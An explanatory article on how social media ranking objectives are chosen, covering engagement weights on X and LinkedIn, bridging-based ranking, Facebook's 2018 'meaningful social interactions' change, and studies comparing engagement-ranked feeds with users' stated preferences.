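# Choosing objectives for ranking systems meant to improve public discourse

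## What a ranking system is told to maximise

A ranking system is software that decides the order in which a website or app shows things to a person. The best-known examples are the feeds of Facebook, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. Each service has far more posts or videos than anyone could look at, so the software picks a few and orders them. Comment sections on news sites also rank replies, and X's Community Notes feature ranks short explanations that users write for misleading posts.

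A ranking system gives each item a score and sorts items by it. The ranking objective is the quantity its designers built it to maximise. On most large platforms the objective is engagement, meaning user actions the company can observe, such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Critics hold that engagement ranking makes public discussion angrier and more divided. They have proposed other objectives, including agreement between opposed groups, less abuse, greater accuracy and a fairer sample of what people think. Some governments want feeds to protect stability. The software needs a formula, and all of these goals are much harder to express as a formula than in words.

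### How a feed gets its order

Large feeds follow much the same steps. When someone opens the For You page on X, the software first gathers recent posts from accounts the person follows and posts from strangers that resemble what the person has engaged with before. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts the total at about 1,700 posts in the 2025 version of the code. The software then filters out duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A machine-learning model predicts how the person would react to each remaining post. The notes to X's published code (X, 2026) list fifteen such reactions, including liking, replying, pausing over a post, muting its author and reporting it. The software combines the predictions into one score per post, sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*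 (2026) describes the same sequence at LinkedIn, followed by a last round of company rules.

The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability that the user takes the first action on the list (such as a like), p₂ the probability of the next (such as a reply), and so on. Each w is a weight, the number of points the corresponding action earns. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a simulation modelled on X's ranker, uses this sum with four actions, and the older LinkedIn model in *From Features to Transformers* (2025) also combines its predictions linearly. Weights can be negative. On X, a predicted block, mute or report lowers a post's score.

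The probabilities are predictions of what users will do, such as whether they will reply, and engineers can check them against what users went on to do. But data can't determine how many likes a reply is worth, so someone at the company has to decide the weights. Companies often do this by experiment, trying several settings on different groups of users and keeping the one that does best on a headline figure such as time spent. Someone still has to decide which headline figure to use.

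Platforms can change these weights considerably, as X did between 2023 and 2026. In the weights that Twitter (now X) published in 2023, a reply counted for 27 likes, and a reply that the post's author engaged with counted for 150, as Bekavac and Mayer recount. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in the weights X published in August 2026, sharing a post by copying its link earned around 20 points, a reply, quote or private share around 5, following the author 4, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, which made a reply worth about ten likes instead of 27.

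Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and gives post B a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If likes and replies earned one point each, A would score 0.11 and B 0.05, so A would rank first. With the same predictions and the August 2026 weights, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.16, so B ranks first.

Outsiders often cannot see this part of the system. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that the code release did not include the 2023 formula, which Twitter kept in a separate file because engineers adjusted it so often. He also warned that although Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, this did not mean two to four times the audience, because scores only determine how posts rank against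 each other. The August 2026 figures are probably out of date too. Mick, a user who follows the releases, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* in December 2026 that the weight on a predicted "not interested" tap had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

Designers of a ranking system decide what to count as well as how to weight it. The LinkedIn model in *From Features to Transformers* included a combined label, "Contribution", which was 1 if a member liked, commented on or shared a post. An angry comment therefore counted the same as a friendly one under this label.

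### Engagement and its rivals

A reasonable argument for maximising engagement is that people show what they want by what they do, so a company serves them by giving them more of it. But people also stop to look at things they would not have chosen to see. Their stated preferences, meaning what they ask for in a survey, can differ a lot from what they click on.

One alternative is to keep engagement as the objective but penalise posts for another quality, usually toxicity. In this field, toxicity means rude or disrespectful language that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. A classifier, a program trained on examples labelled by people, normally gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The ranker can then lower or hide high-scoring posts.

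Stability, meaning the absence of unrest, violence or sudden swings in opinion, can enter the formula in the same way, as a penalty. Much depends on how whoever sets the objective defines it. A riot threatens stability under any definition, but a lawful strike or an election campaign that shifts many votes in a week does so only under some.

Bridging is more ambitious, because it gives the ranker something to look for as well as something to avoid. A bridging ranker favours items that people on both sides of a divide approve of, or that someone judges likely to build understanding between them. Aviv Ovadya, a technologist then at Harvard's Belfer Center, made the case for it in 2022, first in a Belfer Center blog post, *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?*, and then at length in *Bridging-Based Ranking*. The longer piece starts from how ranking affects the people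 who write posts. Attention brings money, power and status, so a feed that distributes attention rewards politicians, journalists and anyone else who needs an audience. Divisive posts draw engagement because people have good evolutionary reasons to pay attention when someone warns them of an enemy. An engagement ranker then gives those posts still more attention, and ambitious people learn to produce more of them while sober work gets less attention. Ovadya proposes changing the ranking so that bridging posts earn the attention.

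Ovadya and the researcher Luke Thorburn made up a simple example with two parties, green and blue, in which a ranker has to order four posts for Igor, a green. An engagement ranker infers Igor's party from his behaviour and favours posts that other greens liked. A bridging ranker puts the one post that members of both parties liked first, even though no green wrote it, and the most divisive post last. Ovadya distinguished this from simply showing people posts from the other side, which some evidence suggests can make polarization worse.

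Ovadya concedes in a footnote that researchers disagree about how far recommendation systems cause division, and that his argument assumes the choice of ranking makes a difference. If cable news and the party system cause most of the division, reordering a feed will not reduce it much. He answers that social media also changes the incentives of those other media, and that a democracy close to breakdown should take any reduction in division it can get.

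One can also object in principle to rewarding agreement between opposing camps. Two hostile camps may share a prejudice against a third group, and a post that appeals to that prejudice will please both. Campaigns against an injustice usually divide people at first, so a ranker that rewards agreement will tend to rank their posts low.

### Three ways to measure bridging

The most direct method is to ask people on both sides to rate an item, and to promote it only if both sides approve. Community Notes works roughly like this. Such ratings are the best evidence of approval, but the method is slow because an item has no score until people rate it, and organised groups can rate in bad faith.

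A platform can also predict the approval by training a model on past ratings or reactions to estimate how left-leaning and right-leaning users would each receive a new post. Every post then gets a score moments after it appears, which a fast-moving feed needs. But the model's mistakes carry over into the scores, and the model has to classify users as left-leaning or right-leaning before it can make these predictions.

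The remaining method uses only the text of each post. A classifier or a language model scores the post for qualities such as curiosity, compassion or careful reasoning, and the ranker raises posts that have them. This works without data on which side each user is on, but only an experiment can give reason to believe that curious or compassionate posts lead to better relations between groups. The method also needs software that handles the language of the posts well. Ovadya noted that the regions where recommendation systems do the most harm are often those whose languages software handles worst, which drew him to methods that rely on patterns of reaction.

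These methods can score the same post differently. A photograph of a puppy scores well on approval from both sides but contains no reasoning. A patient, generous essay on abortion might score well on its text and still get low ratings from half its readers.

### Four posts, four winners' lists

The following example and its numbers are invented. A feed has four posts to rank. The engagement column represents the whole weighted sum described above. The approval columns give the share of left-leaning and right-leaning users who would approve of each post. Toxicity and unrest risk run from 0 to 1.

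| Post | Engagement | Left approval | Right approval | Toxicity | Unrest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry attack | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| News report | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Civil protest call | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Cat photo | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Four simple objectives turn these figures into the scores below, with the winner under each in bold.

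| Post | Engagement alone | Left × right approval | Engagement × (1 − toxicity) | Engagement × (1 − unrest risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry attack | **0.30** | 0.09 | 0.06 | **0.18** |
| News report | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.095 | 0.09 |
| Civil protest call | 0.20 | 0.24 | **0.18** | 0.06 |
| Cat photo | 0.15 | **0.49** | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Ranking by engagement puts the attack first, as its critics would expect. The bridging score multiplies the two approvals because a plain average would penalise lopsided approval too little. The attack averages 0.5, not far behind the news report's 0.6, but multiplying lowers its score to 0.09. The bridging score doesn't measure whether a post has any substance, however, so the cat photo ranks first.

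The protest call's ranking is more troubling. Because the call is polite, a toxicity penalty barely affects it, and it rises to the top. A stability penalty moves it to the bottom and returns the angry attack to first place, because the attack, though vile, seems less likely to put people on the streets. That result depends on who gave the protest call its score of 0.7, and an interior ministry would choose a different number from the march's organisers.

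The news report doesn't rank first under any of the scores. A designer could make it rank first under the bridging score by removing non-political posts, including the cat post, but someone would then have to decide which posts are political. None of the columns shows whether the news report is true.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Nobody can measure the health of public discussion directly, so every ranking objective uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. For example, clicks are a proxy for interest, and approval from both sides is a proxy for understanding. A specification failure occurs when a system does well on its stated objective but badly on the goal that objective stood for. The cat photo's 0.49 is a mild example. The software had no bug and found the highest score available, but the score was a poor description of what its designers wanted.

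Such failures are common. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that tracked a goal well tends to stop tracking it once people make it a target. This can happen in two quite different ways.

A ranker can select overrated posts even when nobody games the score. Suppose a post's score is its true value plus random error, where value and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of a post's lead over the typical post is then error. For a middling post, the lead is small, so the error is too. But a ranker takes the few highest-scoring posts from a pool, which on X contains well over a thousand, so it tends to pick the posts whose scores most overstate their value.

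It also happens because people adapt. In 2012 YouTube switched its main measure from views to watch time. Both are forms of engagement, but the change encouraged people to make longer videos, as Ovadya recounts. People can adapt to any alternative to engagement too. Writers who lose reach for swearing can learn to express contempt politely, and a feed that rewards agreement will attract people who specialise in agreeable but empty posts.

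### Why newest-first is also a choice

Because a ranking formula can go wrong in so many ways, a platform might drop it and show posts in chronological order instead. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives this idea some legal support, since it requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and a chronological feed can meet that condition.

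A chronological feed removes the loop in which engagement brings attention, which brings more engagement. It is also easy to understand, and users can check it against the posts' timestamps. But it still has an objective, recency, which is why Ovadya calls it "recency-based ranking". Ranking by recency rewards frequent posting. If a user follows ten friends who each post once a day and one campaigner who posts forty times, the campaigner fills forty of the day's fifty slots, or 80% of the feed. Nobody chose that outcome, except by choosing the rule. An engagement ranker can at least limit repeats from one author, as X's does.

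Ovadya also pointed to WhatsApp and text messaging in Kenya, India and Brazil. They show messages in chronological order, yet seem to suffer many of the problems people blame on engagement ranking, though he admitted this would be difficult to prove. Chronological order is also impractical for a service like YouTube, where most of what a person might watch comes from channels they have never heard of.

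He concluded that no default is neutral, which is hard to dispute. He also thought the affected public should have a say in the choice, though that has its own difficulties, and that bridging should be the default in the meantime. This last view needs evidence that bridging does what he hoped.

### Reading the survey results

That evidence has to come from outside the ranker, since a system that maximises a score will do well on that score. Researchers mostly use surveys. They give some people a changed feed and others the usual one, then later ask both groups the same questions.

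The most common question is about affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Researchers measure it with a feeling thermometer, which asks a person to rate a group from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. The gap falls to 56 if the ratings move to 78 and 22, but also if they move to 76 and 20, where the person feels colder towards their own party and no warmer towards the other. It therefore helps to know which rating changed.

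A feeling thermometer measures warmth towards the other party, which is itself a proxy. Warmer feelings are usually better, but they do not guarantee a safer country. In Stanford's Strengthening Democracy Challenge, which tested ways of improving Americans' political attitudes, one treatment reduced hostility towards the other party but increased support for partisan violence.

Studies often report their results in standard deviations rather than degrees. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If it is 20 degrees, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a shift of two degrees. If the answers follow a bell curve, that shift would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 54th percentile. An effect of 0.5 would move the same person to about the 69th.

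Standard deviations let researchers compare results from a feeling thermometer with those from a five-point question about trust, or combine several questions into an index with no natural scale. But the size of a difference in standard deviations depends on the sample. A two-degree difference is more standard deviations when people give similar answers than when their answers range widely from 0 to 100.

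## Facebook's 2018 change to reward conversation

In January 2018 Facebook gave its News Feed a new ranking objective, which it said would be good for users. Outsiders know a lot about what followed because Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked many internal documents in 2021.

Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced the change in a post on Facebook. As Fortune (2018) reported, the company's product teams would stop concentrating on relevant content and start helping people have "more meaningful social interactions", which Facebook shortened to MSI. Users would see more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching video was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and expected time spent on Facebook to fall. A week later, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, promised in *News Feed FYI* that the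 news people still saw would come more often from publications that users trusted.

The company also had a less publicised motive, which was to keep users from leaving. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article that draws on leaked memos and training videos, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, that people had for years been writing fewer posts of their own, and that staff feared users would eventually leave. The two motives were compatible. One employee said in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

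### What a comment was worth

Facebook used points to measure how meaningful each interaction was. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

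A holiday photo with 100 likes and two long comments would earn 160 points before multipliers, while a political jibe with ten likes and 20 long comments from people arguing would earn 610. An angry comment counts as much as a friendly one, as with LinkedIn's "Contribution" label.

Soon after the change, BuzzFeed, an online publisher skilled at making things go viral, drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments with a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". Many of the comments came from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal posts struggled. In the fall of 2018 its chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13%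 in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own data scientists took up the complaint in a memo and concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was making angry voices louder. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

The change was meant to favour friends, but it also rewarded publishers through a part of the formula called downstream MSI. *Ranking for engagement*, by the economists Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), quotes a leaked document on how this worked. A user's like on a newspaper's post counted for little, because the newspaper was not the user's friend. But the post gained points if Facebook predicted that the user would reshare it and that the user's friends would then comment, react and reshare. A publisher could therefore do well by posting things for friends to argue about.

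### How parties and publishers adapted

The evidence that people changed what they posted comes mostly from interviews. In an April 2019 internal report, two Facebook researchers described what European political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

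As far as the reporting shows, nobody checked the Polish figure against the party's posts, and a party that has become more negative may want to blame an algorithm. Still, parties in several countries made similar admissions about their own conduct. Other evidence is weaker. The security firm Constella Intelligence found 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages in the 15 months after the Catalan separatist clashes of fall 2017, but that period started before Facebook's change and coincided with a national crisis.

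The change had some of its intended effects. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would, and users found posts shared by close connections more trustworthy and meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. Comments declined more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose in tests. But a 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users of the new feed and a group kept off recent MSI changes for six months (listed in Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*). Another 2018 test found 0.5% more people reporting the highest level of satisfaction, while in repeated surveys that summer many users felt that their feeds had got worse.

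Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that a ranking change was not their source. That is true, but the narrower claim in the memos was that the formula rewarded outrage. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding this when he said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had an integrity team to track that down.

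### The fixes

The integrity team proposed fixes. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the downstream MSI term for posts about civic matters and health, after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo, he was open to testing it but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

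This made the fix very hard to approve. The staff argued that MSI points were a bad measure of meaningful interaction, but the company judged their proposal by its effect on MSI points. A fix that removed heated arguments from the feed would reduce comments and so count as a failure. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

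Facebook took three years to cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, reconstructs the history of that weight from the leaked documents. The weights below are multiples of the weight of a like.

| Period | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
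| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook had reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than clicking "like" and showed a stronger response. By 2019 its data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. That year the company came close to giving different emotions different weights worldwide, but it dropped the proposal. Some staff had principled doubts, and one pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes.

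Critics objected to the Post's emphasis on anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argued that Facebook had raised the weight of all five new emojis, with consequences it did not intend. Reason (2021) pointed out that people clicked "love" about 25 times as often as "angry", 11 billion times a week against 429 million. At five points each, the angry clicks would come to about 2.1 billion points a week, compared with 55 billion from love and 63 billion from likes. Anger therefore supplied a small part of the total, but a ranker compares individual posts, so a post that mostly makes people angry could still get a large boost.

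When Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Activity may have held steady because the weight affected only a small share of points. The result also suggests that Facebook could have made at least one fix years earlier with little loss of activity.

Penalties for bad posts had a separate flaw. Facebook often demoted a post by halving its score, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred points, while a few posts scored a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even after Facebook halved their scores.

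### Why more sharing can mean less truth

Germano and colleagues built a mathematical model of what happens when a platform gives shares and likes more weight in its ranking. Each reader has a belief about some question, such as the benefit of a vaccine, and each news item carries a signal about the answer. Beliefs and signals both come from bell curves centred on the truth, so most readers and most items are roughly right. Readers can tell from a headline which side an item is on, but must click to learn how extreme it is. Most readers prefer items on their own side, and items ranked near the top get more clicks.

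After clicking, a reader may "highlight" the item, meaning like or share it, but only if it lies within half a standard deviation of the reader's own belief. Even then, only active readers do so. The probability that a reader is active is

p(x) = 1 − exp[−(1/2α) · ((x − c)/σ)^(2α)]

where c is the dividing line between the sides, σ is the standard deviation of readers' beliefs, and α is at least 1. If α is 1, a reader exactly on the line never highlights anything. A reader one standard deviation away is active with probability 39%, and one two standard deviations away with probability 86%.

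The platform ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1 point, and a highlight adds η (eta) points, a weight the platform chooses. If a fraction m of the people who click on an item also highlight it, an average click on it adds 1 + ηm points. Suppose 2% of clickers highlight a moderate item and 10% highlight an extreme one. A click adds 1 point to either item when η is 0, but raising η to 30 makes an average click add 1.6 points to the moderate item and 4 to the extreme one. The extreme item then moves up the ranking, where it gets more clicks and therefore more highlights.

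In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and the items people clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6, on a scale where the items' standard deviation was 3. The gap between what the two sides read also grew, from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement rose, so a platform paid for engagement would want a high η, even though a low one would leave its readers better informed. The economists suggest taxing the platform for each highlight. The tax would make a high η less profitable without requiring a government to decide which posts are false.

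This result depends on extreme readers sharing more. In an earlier version, *Crowding Out the Truth?*, Germano and colleagues (2022) also simulated readers who were all equally likely to be active. Raising η then brought people closer to the truth on average (1.7 away, down from 2.4), because most readers were near the truth and their shares reflected it. The published article cites data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which people at the ideological extremes accounted for a disproportionate amount of the sharing of political news, but not of sport and entertainment. This is an argument for treating politics differently from other subjects, as Facebook began to do in 2020.

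The model puts the truth at or near the midpoint between the two sides, so moderates are right by assumption. The economists acknowledge that results may change if the truth lies far to one side. They measure "misinformation" as distance from the truth, which is not the same as falsehood. The model also leaves out two things that worried Facebook's staff. Its readers highlight only what they agree with, whereas many of BuzzFeed's 16,000 comments were hostile. Its supply of news items is also fixed, so no party learns to write nastier posts. The model therefore shows that the feed could have become more extreme even if nobody had adapted to it.

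Germano and colleagues then looked for the effect in surveys. In Italy, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, before and after January 2018. The internet group became 4.6 percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the moderate centre. Before the change, an average of 36% of the whole sample did so. The internet group's affective polarization also rose. Germano and colleagues put this rise at 0.9 of a standard deviation in their text, but their estimates (0.067 on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.57) work out to about 0.12. In the United States, Facebook users became more likely than users of other social media to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, by about a sixth of a standard deviation.

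These results fit the model but are not conclusive. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, and Italy held a general election in March 2018. The estimates held up when the economists excluded January to March, and the two groups had not been diverging beforehand, but people who follow politics online may also have reacted differently to the election's aftermath. The 2020 election experiments with Meta found no significant change in attitudes, but the economists argue that altering some users' feeds for three months can miss the effects of changing everyone's.

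### What platform staff concluded about quality

Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a day-long workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. The participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back. Platforms that kept some users on roughly chronological feeds found that those users spent much less time on the platform and returned less often, and the difference lasted for months or years.

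They also agreed that adding scores for an item's own quality, such as a penalty for clickbait, often increases long-term retention, meaning how regularly people return. In one experiment, Facebook removed many of these scores from the ranking of some users' feeds. After a month those users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube found a similar pattern when it ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose above the comparison group's within three months.

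Most companies decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks, so they would have seen only the loss. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee and one of the paper's authors, told Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* that it was hard to persuade a company to accept worse figures now for a benefit two years away.

The practitioners were hopeful about asking users directly. In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that the posts with the widest reach got more "bad" answers and fewer "good" ones than average. It intended to use the answers to justify demoting such posts. Former employees have said it chose the question because the answers tracked its existing measures of misinformation. In a 15-day test on political content, ranking partly by whether users would call a post worth their time cut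 views of misinformation by 12%.

Few users answer such surveys, so platforms have to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Cunningham and colleagues had no clear public evidence that survey-based ranking improved retention. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *Retentive Relevance*, that a survey-based signal improved engagement, retention and content quality on a social media platform. But their test lasted 14 days, too short to show a reversal like the one Facebook saw after two years.

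Even good retention figures would not show that public discussion had improved. People may return to a feed because it has less clickbait and still think no better of their opponents. The workshop's participants reported that ranking changes seldom moved broad measures such as well-being or polarization by as much as 0.05 standard deviations within six months.

### What is known of the feed now

Public information about Facebook's weights is old. In October 2021 spokesperson Dani Lever confirmed that the angry reaction still had a weight of zero. The company did not publish its other weights, often saying that doing so would help people with bad intentions, and it had said it used more than 10,000 signals. It has also said that it uses predicted survey answers, and Cunningham and colleagues cite reporting that in 2021 it removed all weight from predicted comments and shares on civic posts.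 Iyer said in 2024 that engagement still dominated ranking, with quality signals added on.

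## Engagement ranking on X and what its users wanted

Outside researchers could test X more easily than Facebook because in 2023 X let users switch between the ranked For You feed and a Following feed, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Researchers could compare the two feeds for the same person and ask that person which posts they wanted to see.

### What the algorithm picked

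*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users in February 2023, when X was still called Twitter. The first set was the ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have put at the top of the person's feed. A browser extension recorded these and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. The second set was the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The researchers shuffled the two sets together and asked participants to judge the author's mood and their own for each tweet. For political tweets, participants also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how they felt about each side after reading the tweet. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

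The figures below are differences between the engagement feed and the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If anger follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations puts the average political tweet in the engagement feed at about the 77th percentile for anger among political tweets in the chronological feed. The political tweets the algorithm chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt worse about their opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Readers reported a little more happiness after reading the algorithm's tweets, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The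 researchers had expected these tweets to leave readers happier and calmer, since platforms want people to come back.

The chronological feed came from the same accounts, so the difference between the feeds reflects the ranking rather than whom people follow. That difference may understate the algorithm's influence, because people often discover accounts to follow through the algorithm. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* cites another audit of the platform, from 2023, that also found more emotionally charged and toxic posts in the ranked timeline.

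Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed than with the chronological one. But the study's participants rated the engagement feed's tweets only slightly higher overall than the chronological feed's, and rated its political tweets lower (last row of the table). These ratings may not reflect how Twitter users in general respond to their feeds, because participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they judged twenty tweets one by one instead of scrolling.

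### Ranking by what people ask for

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty, with ties broken at random. Compared with the engagement feed, it had less anger, partisanship and hostility between the parties, and its readers felt happier.

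Almost all of the political improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own party. Attacks on the opposing party remained about as common as before. Readers' feelings about either party after reading did not differ significantly between the new feed and the engagement feed.

Earlier research on Facebook found the opposite pattern for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from the user's own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own party deliberately as well as by reflex, in which case asking them to reflect will not remove the bias.

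Two features of the test may have made the result look worse. Half of the twenty tweets came from the engagement ranking, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. The three-point scale also produced many ties. If a user said yes to six tweets, was indifferent to eight and said no to six, chance would decide which of the eight filled the last four places. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, they got a feed with much less hostility and no increase in one-sidedness. Users had not asked for this tie-breaking rule, so the researchers chose part of the objective themselves.

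### Why behaviour can mislead about wants

Economists have usually trusted what people do, their revealed preferences, over what they say, because survey answers often fail to predict behaviour and people may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Engagement ranking also relies on the assumption that people's behaviour is a better guide to what they want than their statements are.

Under the theory of inconsistent preferences, one person can have two sets of preferences, and their behaviour reveals a mixture of both. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic decisions (system 1) from slow, deliberate ones (system 2). Scrolling involves mostly fast decisions, so a ranker trained on clicks and pauses learns what catches a person's attention, which may differ from what they would choose after a moment's thought.

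The following numbers are invented. Suppose that while scrolling, a woman acts on impulse 70% of the time and on reflection 30% of the time. On impulse, she opens an insulting post about a politician with probability 0.60 and a report on the politician's budget with probability 0.20. On reflection, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.60. Her overall rates are

insult: 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435

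report: 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.32

An engagement ranker puts the insult first. If the user acted on impulse only 30% of the time, the rates would be 0.215 for the insult and 0.48 for the report, and the report would come first, although what she wants on reflection would be the same. The ranker has data only on the totals, and a rate of 0.435 for the insult could equally come from someone who enjoys insults and opens them after careful thought. The company can't tell these two people apart by collecting more clicks, so it needs other evidence, such as survey answers or whether the person is still using the service months later.

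*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. The results suggest that people are more likely to choose the first kind and enjoy it more, but that they feel their time was less well spent and are less willing to pay for the service or use it again. On this evidence, a company that maximises immediate choices could lose customers.

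Stated preferences are also imperfect evidence, and they depend on what users are asked. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that belonged in an ideal feed. They also judged feeds as a whole, weighing the balance of perspectives. Milli and colleagues asked only about individual tweets, but someone might say no to each tweet from an opponent and still want some of them in their feed. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) asked a broader question by letting users set weights on their values, which produced feeds very different from those ranked by engagement.

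### Replies to posts people object to

Some kinds of engagement are more misleading than others about what users want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the For You and Following feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 for their Stanford-led study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They scored each participant's own values on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19, which includes caring, tradition and societal security, and used a language model to rate how strongly each post expressed those values. They then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You.

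They compared the results using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the algorithm favours values in the same order as the person does, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. For the algorithm's selection from those posts, the correlation was −0.15, so the selection tended slightly to favour values people said they cared less about.

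The table shows the same measure by party, along with figures for participants' own activity in the 24 hours after the researchers collected their feeds.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

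People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies had little connection with those values. Epstein and colleagues think this is because people often reply in order to object. The ranking model counts an angry reply as a sign of interest and shows the person more posts of the same kind, some of which draw more angry replies.

Replies were the rarest of the recorded actions, at 6.8%, but Twitter's 2023 weights counted each reply as much as 27 likes. If the ranker simply added up past actions instead of predicting new ones, 7 replies would score 189 points and 93 likes would score 93, so replies would supply two-thirds of the total.

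This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. The data on personal behaviour cover 961 actions by 149 people, of which about 65 were replies. The algorithm also favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and concern for nature. That general tendency might explain much of the gap between the parties even if nobody replied to anything. A repeat of the study found the gap again, with Democrats at −0.20 and Republicans at 0.04.

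Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article, overstates the evidence in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Participants' likes and reposts, which made up 93% of their actions, mostly went to posts that matched their values.

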